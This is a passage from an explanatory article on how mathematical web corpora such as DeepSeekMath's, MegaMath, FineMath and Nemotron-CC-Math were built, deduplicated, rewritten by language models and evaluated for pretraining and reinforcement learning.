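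This does not contradict the Minerva results, which never separated the effect of papers from that of web pages. Shao and colleagues say their finding should be taken "with a grain of salt" because they did not test papers in combination with other data, with larger models, or on specialised tasks such as putting formal proofs into ordinary language. They still kept papers at 10% of the training text for DeepSeekMath-Base. Their tests consist largely of school, competition and exam problems, which research papers rarely work through step by step.

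Training on mathematical web pages also improved scores outside mathematics. After training on the second-round corpus alone, the small model rose from 24.5% to 32.3% on MMLU and from 28.1% to 32.5% on BBH, a set of tasks that mostly require multi-step reasoning. A model trained instead on 400 billion general tokens scored 25.9% and 27.7%, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

MMLU includes mathematics and science questions. Each question has four options, and the model started at the level of guessing, so part of its gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. DeepSeekMath-Base also scored higher than the finished code model, with 54.9% against 49.1% on MMLU and 59.5% against 55.2% on BBH, but it was trained on other text as well as mathematics.

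### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The best-known DeepSeekMath score, 51.7% on MATH, comes from a model that went through two more stages of training after DeepSeekMath-Base. Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 776,000 examples of problems with solutions, including some from the GSM8K and MATH collections, which raised its MATH score from 36.2% to 46.8%. They then added the remaining 4.9 points with a new form of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, scores them with a reward model, and makes answers more probable if they score above the group's average and less probable if below.

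Continual pretraining had already raised the model's score from about 12.5% to 36.2%, roughly 60% of the total improvement. The web corpus was only part of that training, so some of the gain must have come from the other ingredients.

Shao and colleagues also looked at what reinforcement learning had changed. They sampled many answers to each problem from the model before and after this stage. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote, which takes the most common answer, but not the chance that at least one of the answers was right. The model apparently became more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and did not learn to solve new problems.

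If that is right, the earlier stages determined which problems the model could solve at all. Shao and colleagues add that their reinforcement learning may have been limited because it used only questions from the fine-tuning stage and a simple sampling method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, raises the same possibility as a reason for adding reasoning examples before reinforcement learning.

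### Later uses of the recipe

DeepSeek never released the corpus, so outsiders cannot inspect its pages or rerun the comparisons. The method was easier to copy, and DeepSeek reused it within months. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) started from different seed sites, including Stack Exchange's mathematics forum, and collected 221 billion mathematical tokens in three rounds, nearly twice as many as the first corpus. This suggests that the original process left much of the available mathematical text uncollected.

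FastText separates words at spaces, which Chinese does not use, so Zhu and colleagues first split the text with their language model's tokenizer. They attribute a significant improvement in recall to this change. They ran a controlled test of their new code data but not of the larger mathematical corpus, so it is unclear whether the extra pages made the model better at mathematics.

DeepSeek has since published less detail about its mathematical data. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), mathematics is still a core part of a training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, but the report doesn't state how large the mathematical part is or how it was collected. When gathering long documents, the developers prioritized scientific papers and technical reports.

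Alibaba's Qwen team built larger corpora using similar methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, retrained a fastText classifier repeatedly and used the URLs of retrieved pages to find pages the classifier had missed. They then used a small language model to grade the pages for quality. Their first corpus had 700 billion tokens and their second had more than a trillion. These totals include books, code, exam questions and problems written by a language model, and Yang and colleagues do not say how much came from the web.

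For *MegaMath* (2025), the developers likewise started with a classifier trained on OpenWebMath and random pages.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, applied the loop to pages about programming. They had no equivalent of OpenWebMath, so they first labeled 500,000 seed pages. They then followed DeepSeek closely, using the same 10% rule and hand-marked paths such as stackoverflow.com/questions. Three rounds yielded about 220 gigabytes of text. They also ran the procedure on existing web corpora.

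Essential AI tested the part that came from one of these, FineWeb, in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). It trained a model on equal parts of these programming pages and Python code. The model solved 26.2% of the problems in an extended version of HumanEval, while a model trained with general web text in place of the programming pages solved 28.0%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the retrieved pages gave no visible benefit in this test.

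The Essential AI researchers also used DeepSeek's hand-marked URLs to measure recall. They chose 42 web addresses where at least 90% of the pages are mathematical and counted how many of those pages a classifier finds. A plain fastText classifier found 74.6% of them while keeping 3.8% of all pages in the sample. With a lower threshold, it found 98.5% but kept 47.9% of all pages. Topic labels from a 32-billion-parameter language model found 98.0% while keeping only 0.5%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw the same trade-off between recall and the share of pages kept with their own classifier.

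The figures show how much a stronger classifier can gain, but they do not measure the recall of the DeepSeekMath loop, because this fastText classifier was a simple baseline without DeepSeek's repeated rounds. The stronger classifier also needs a lot of compute. Even after the researchers trained a small model to imitate the large one, labeling 23.6 billion pages took about 90,000 GPU-hours.

Yandex's developers made a similar choice. Their early 180-million-parameter classifier was fast and precise, but it discarded too many useful mathematical pages. They replaced it with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that removes the obvious rejects and an 8-billion-parameter model that grades the rest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the resulting corpus has 177 billion tokens of mathematical web pages.

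## MegaMath and the tests of larger and cleaner corpora

DeepSeek kept its corpus private, and at the start of 2025 the largest open collection of mathematical web pages, InfiMM-WebMath, was less than half as big. In April 2025 Fan Zhou, Zengzhi Wang and colleagues at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released a much larger one. According to *MegaMath*, it contains 371.6 billion tokens of English text and code:

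| Part | Tokens (billions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web | 263.9 | Pages from Common Crawl |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 15.1 | A selection of these pages, rewritten by a language model |
| MegaMath-Code | 28.1 | Mathematical programs from a public code collection |
| Translated code | 7.2 | Programs that a language model converted to Python |
| Questions and answers | 7.0 | Problems from web pages, with solutions that language models completed or tidied |
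| Text and code blocks | 50.3 | Calculations from web pages, each with a Python program |

The first two parts make up the 279 billion web tokens, and the last three make up the 64.5 billion synthetic tokens. Some web pages are counted twice in these totals because MegaMath-Web-Pro consists of rewritten pages from MegaMath-Web. For the text and code blocks, a language model picked out calculations and wrote a program for each. The developers then ran the programs and kept only those that gave the expected result.

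### Two passes over the archive

Zhou and colleagues thought that OpenWebMath's initial search for mathematical markup had missed many pages. They therefore extracted text from the English pages in 99 Common Crawl snapshots, from 2014 to 2024, before testing for mathematics. The best extraction tool was too slow to run on everything, so they worked in two passes:

1. Rewrite the equations in each page's HTML as LaTeX.
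2. Extract the text with the fast tool Resiliparse, and keep pages that score above a loose threshold on a fastText classifier.
3. Remove near-copies.
4. Return to the HTML of the remaining pages, rewrite the equations again, and extract the text with Trafilatura, which is slower but removes more boilerplate.
5. Score the new text with a retrained classifier and discard the pages that fail.

The rewriting step converts MathML and the output of KaTeX, an alternative to MathJax, into LaTeX. It also converts superscript and subscript tags, so `x<sup>2</sup>` becomes LaTeX for x squared instead of `x2`, and replaces special characters such as ≤ with LaTeX commands.

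Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, for 15 billion tokens on mathematical pages from one 2024 snapshot. Their "Core" average covers GSM8K, MATH and three sets of simpler word problems, including MAWPS.

| Extraction | GSM8K | MATH | MAWPS | Core average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura, original HTML | 5.9% | 4.3% | 44.8% | 22.0% |
| Resiliparse, rewritten HTML | 5.8% | 3.9% | 47.3% | 22.5% |
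| Trafilatura, rewritten HTML | 7.0% | 3.9% | 49.5% | 23.8% |

The model scored 11.2% on Core before this training, so most of the improvement came simply from training on mathematical pages, and the HTML changes added 1.8 points. Oddly, that gain is entirely on word problems, which contain few formulas. On MATH, whose problems are full of LaTeX, the score fell by about 20 problems out of 5,000. A model that solves 4% of MATH is probably too weak to show whether intact equations help.

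Retraining the classifier made a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues had developed the first version on a single snapshot, with OpenWebMath pages as the positive examples, and it was less accurate on pages from other years. For the second version, they sampled pages from every snapshot and had Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, grade their relevance to mathematics from 0 to 5. They also added worked solutions to the positive examples. To compare the two versions, they trained TinyLlama for 5 billion tokens on the tenth of the 2024 pages that each classifier scored highest. The Core average rose from 22.4% with the old classifier to 28.9% with the new one, and the MATH score rose from 3.2% to 5.4%. The new labels alone accounted for 4.8 points of the 6.5-point gain on Core.

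The developers also measured the classifier directly with the F1 score, which combines precision $p$ and recall $q$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

The classifier easily scored above 90% on pages like its training data, but averaged only 81.8% on papers, textbooks, encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Standardising the text (for example, by ignoring capital letters) and changing the training data raised that average to 98.8%. The documents in the second test came from MathPile, a mathematical corpus, so the result probably reflects recall more than the ability to reject unsuitable web pages.

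### How the deduplication works

Snapshots from eleven years contain many near-copies, and removing them before the second pass saves a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates the overlap between two documents, or their Jaccard similarity $S$, without comparing them in full. $S$ is the number of short text sequences the documents share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. If they have 100 distinct sequences between them and share 80, $S$ is 0.8.

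A hash function gives every sequence a fixed but random-looking number, and MinHash records the lowest number in each document. The lowest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, so the two recorded numbers match with probability $S$. MegaMath's pipeline does this with 110 hash functions, arranged in 11 groups of 10, and flags a pair of documents if all 10 numbers match in at least one group.

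A given group matches completely with probability $S^{10}$, so all 11 groups fail to match with probability $(1-S^{10})^{11}$. With $b$ functions in each of $r$ groups, the chance of flagging a pair is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-S^b)^r$$

For documents with a similarity of 0.75, $S^{10}$ is 0.056, and $P$ is $1 - 0.944^{11}$, or about 47%. $P$ is only 1% at a similarity of 0.5 and 99% at 0.9. The groups thus produce a fairly sharp cutoff, whereas a single hash function would match half the time even at 0.5.

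Zhou and colleagues chose these settings by training models on pages from 2014. With 14 groups of 9 hashes, which flags about two thirds of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, 16 billion tokens remained and the Core average was 17.3%. With 9 groups of 13, which flags about a fifth of such pairs, 30 billion tokens remained and the average was 17.6%. The chosen settings left 26 billion tokens and gave an average of 19.4%. They also tried deleting repeated passages within documents, but this removed many equations and lowered the scores.

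### Selecting worked solutions

A larger corpus did not always produce a better model. Zhou and colleagues trained TinyLlama separately on several corpora, for 55 billion tokens each. MegaMath-Web is 18 times the size of OpenWebMath, but the model trained on it scored 6.4% on MATH, almost the same as the 6.3% for the model trained on OpenWebMath. The MegaMath-Web model did better on GSM8K, scoring 11.6% against 8.7%.

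A run of this length covers only about a fifth of MegaMath-Web, so its results mainly reflect the average quality of the pages. Training on only the half that the developers' classifier scored highest raised the results to 8.4% on MATH and 15.5% on GSM8K.

Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face had already turned to stricter selection. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) found that OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath contained too little step-by-step reasoning and too many academic papers on advanced topics, so they built a new corpus, FineMath.

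The FineMath team first had Llama-3.1-70B grade web pages, with the top grade for step-by-step solutions at a suitable level, and trained a classifier to imitate its grading. They then listed every domain with at least ten good pages, and added domains that appeared at least ten times in the two older corpora. This resembles DeepSeek's search by domain, but without marking URLs by hand. They extracted 6.5 trillion tokens from these domains with OpenWebMath's code. A second classifier graded this text from 1 to 5 for reasoning and for material at middle-school and high-school level. After deduplication, pages with a grade of at least 3 formed FineMath-3+ (34 billion tokens), and those with at least 4 formed FineMath-4+ (10 billion).

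In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, FineMath-4+ gave twice the GSM8K score of InfiMM-WebMath and six times the MATH score. Applying the FineMath-4+ classifier to InfiMM-WebMath gave a cleaner comparison, because the source and extraction stayed the same. The selected pages worked better than the full corpus, but the improvement stopped after about ten passes over them, probably because of the repetition.

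FineMath's selection criteria closely match the multi-step school and competition problems in GSM8K and MATH. These scores therefore don't show that FineMath is also better for research mathematics, where the academic papers might be more useful.

### Rewriting pages with language models

To build MegaMath-Web-Pro, Zhou and colleagues selected pages with the FineMath classifier, then had Llama-3.3-70B remove irrelevant text and reorganise the rest into a concise, logical form. They accepted a grade of 3 for recent pages but required a 4 for older ones, which had worked less well in training. After 5 billion tokens of training on pages selected by the classifier, the Core average was 18.6% with pages from 2014 and 31.9% with pages from 2024.

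In the 55-billion-token comparison, MegaMath-Web-Pro had the highest scores:

| Corpus | GSM8K | MATH | Core average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 8.7% | 6.3% | 26.6% |
| MegaMath-Web | 11.6% | 6.4% | 30.0% |
| FineMath-3+ | 17.1% | 8.5% | 35.1% |
| FineMath-4+ | 21.1% | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 24.1% | 12.0% | 43.3% |

The developers trained their final models mostly on text that language models had processed. MegaMath-Web-Pro made up 35% of the training text and the original MegaMath-Web only 15%. After training on 50 billion tokens of this mixture, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 30.1% to 56.2% on GSM8K and from 9.2% to 25.1% on MATH.

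Rewriting can also produce bad text. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found documents in MegaMath-Web-Pro that repeat the same few sentences for pages. One repeats the statement that an angle "will be calculated and displayed", yet has a mathematics score of 0.99 in the corpus's metadata. A fastText classifier averages over the words in a document, so repetition does not lower the score. The researchers don't report how common such documents are.

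Their own corpus, Nemotron-CC-Math, appeared in 2025 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They collected page addresses from OpenWebMath, InfiMM-WebMath, FineMath and MegaMath and retrieved the original HTML of 230 million pages. They then opened the pages in Lynx, a text-only browser. Lynx follows the page's layout and keeps equations and code indentation, but it also keeps menus.

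Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, then removed the boilerplate and converted the equations to standard LaTeX. Its instructions allowed it to correct mistakes and rewrite unclear sentences, but not to answer questions on the page. Finally, the researchers graded the results with the FineMath classifier. Pages graded 3 or higher contain 133 billion tokens, and those graded 4 or higher contain 52 billion.

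For example, one physics page calculates how fast heat enters a Styrofoam ice box. OpenWebMath's copy keeps only the equals sign from the step that inserts the known values into a formula. The Lynx text recovers the whole calculation, including the result of 13.3 joules per second.

### NVIDIA's comparison

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the corpora on a much stronger model than TinyLlama. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 300 billion. Mathematics made up 30% of the text in each run, or 90 billion tokens, and only the mathematical corpus changed between runs. The number of passes below is 90 billion divided by the number of tokens in the corpus.

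| Corpus | Passes | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 6.1 | 76.4% | 34.2% |
| MegaMath-Web | 0.3 | 78.2% | 31.6% |
| FineMath-3+ | 2.6 | 79.5% | 34.6% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 0.7 | 80.1% | 44.2% |

OpenWebMath beat the far larger MegaMath-Web on MATH but lost to it on GSM8K. Neither result is strong evidence. All the reported MATH scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that the test used 500 problems. If so, the gap between the two corpora on MATH is only 13 problems and could easily be chance. In this comparison, 264 billion tokens of web pages gave no clear advantage over 15 billion repeated six times.

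Nemotron-CC-Math's lead on MATH is too large to be due to chance alone. FineMath-3+ is the most useful comparison, because the same classifier selected its pages and many of the pages are probably the same. The two corpora differ mainly in extraction, cleaning and size. The difference in size matters less, since 2.6 passes is not much repetition, so better text is a likely reason for the 9.6-point gap. The corpus also improved programming, with the model scoring 37.2% on a version of HumanEval with extra tests, against 32.3% to 34.2% for the others. The researchers attribute this to the corpus keeping code that earlier extraction tools had damaged or deleted.

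It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from recovering the original equations and how much from Phi-4. A language model that corrects errors and rewrites explanations can add its own knowledge, even if it answers no questions. Training a model on the Lynx text without the cleaning step would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not do this.

Four models each cleaned the same 7 million pages. Training on Phi-4's text gave a MATH score of 40.6%, while training on text from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, gave 36.6%. If the gain came simply from the cleaner's knowledge, the largest model should have done best. However, Phi-4 may write explanations in a style that suits the test. The 4-point gap between these cleaners was almost as large as the gap between corpora in shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, where Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ scored 40.6% and FineMath-4+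 35.8%.

MBZUAI and NVIDIA each tested their own corpora and found them to be the best. MegaMath-Web-Pro scored slightly higher than FineMath-4+ on MATH in tests by MBZUAI, which developed it, but slightly lower (34.0% against 35.8%) in 100-billion-token runs by NVIDIA, which had built neither of the two.

### Effects on reinforcement learning

The tests so far measured models directly after training on a corpus. By 2025, however, developers usually followed this training with reinforcement learning, so a corpus could also help by making that stage more effective. Wang, Zhou and colleagues examined this in *OctoThinker* (June 2025), after noticing that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B improved steadily during reinforcement learning while Llama-3.2-3B barely improved. The Llama model tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

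Copies of the Llama model went through mid-training, which is continual pretraining shortly before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Each copy trained on 20 billion tokens from a different web corpus. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 8,000 competition-style problems, with 16 attempts at each. This stage used GRPO, the algorithm introduced with DeepSeekMath.

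Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro was only slightly ahead of the one trained on FineMath-4+, but afterwards the difference was much clearer. Wang and colleagues describe the gains with MegaMath-Web-Pro as significant and those with FineMath-4+ as marginal, though they report the results only as curves. The FineMath model also went back to repeating itself until it reached the token limit.

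The researchers then expanded MegaMath-Web-Pro to 74 billion tokens, using Llama-3.1-70B to rewrite the text, and trained on the new version for longer. Models trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens performed about equally well before reinforcement learning, but the one trained on 100 billion did better afterward. A corpus can therefore have benefits that do not show up in ordinary tests of the base model.

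Wang and Zhou led both projects, so this result does not independently confirm MegaMath's quality. The comparison also does not separate the effect of choosing different pages from the effect of rewriting them. FineMath-4+ contains original web text, while a large Llama model rewrote the text in MegaMath-Web-Pro. The model being trained was a small Llama, which may have benefited from imitating the large one's way of explaining mathematics. Training on the same pages before rewriting would have tested this.

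### Use in recent models

Developers who want as much mathematical text as possible now combine these corpora. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model, also from MBZUAI, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Its mathematical data came to about 344 billion tokens, mostly from MegaMath-Web but also from InfiMM-WebMath, OpenWebMath, textbooks and generated problems. Deduplication reduced OpenWebMath from 14.7 to 10 billion tokens. The developers did not test how much each corpus contributed.

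Specialised models can rely much less on original web pages. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter mathematical model trained from scratch on 237 billion tokens. Questions with answers made up 46% of the mixture, and synthetic documents, such as textbook chapters and lecture notes, made up another 19%. The remaining 35% came from filtered web pages, but about 40% of that text was rewritten, so about a fifth of the mixture was original web text. The developers included web pages mainly for variety of language and style, and expected most of the mathematical knowledge to come from the other sources.

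The finished model solved 94.0% of the problems in the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is much harder than GSM8K. The base model solved at most 16.9%. Most of the improvement came from later training, which included three rounds of reinforcement learning and 5.5 million solutions generated by a 3-billion-parameter model.
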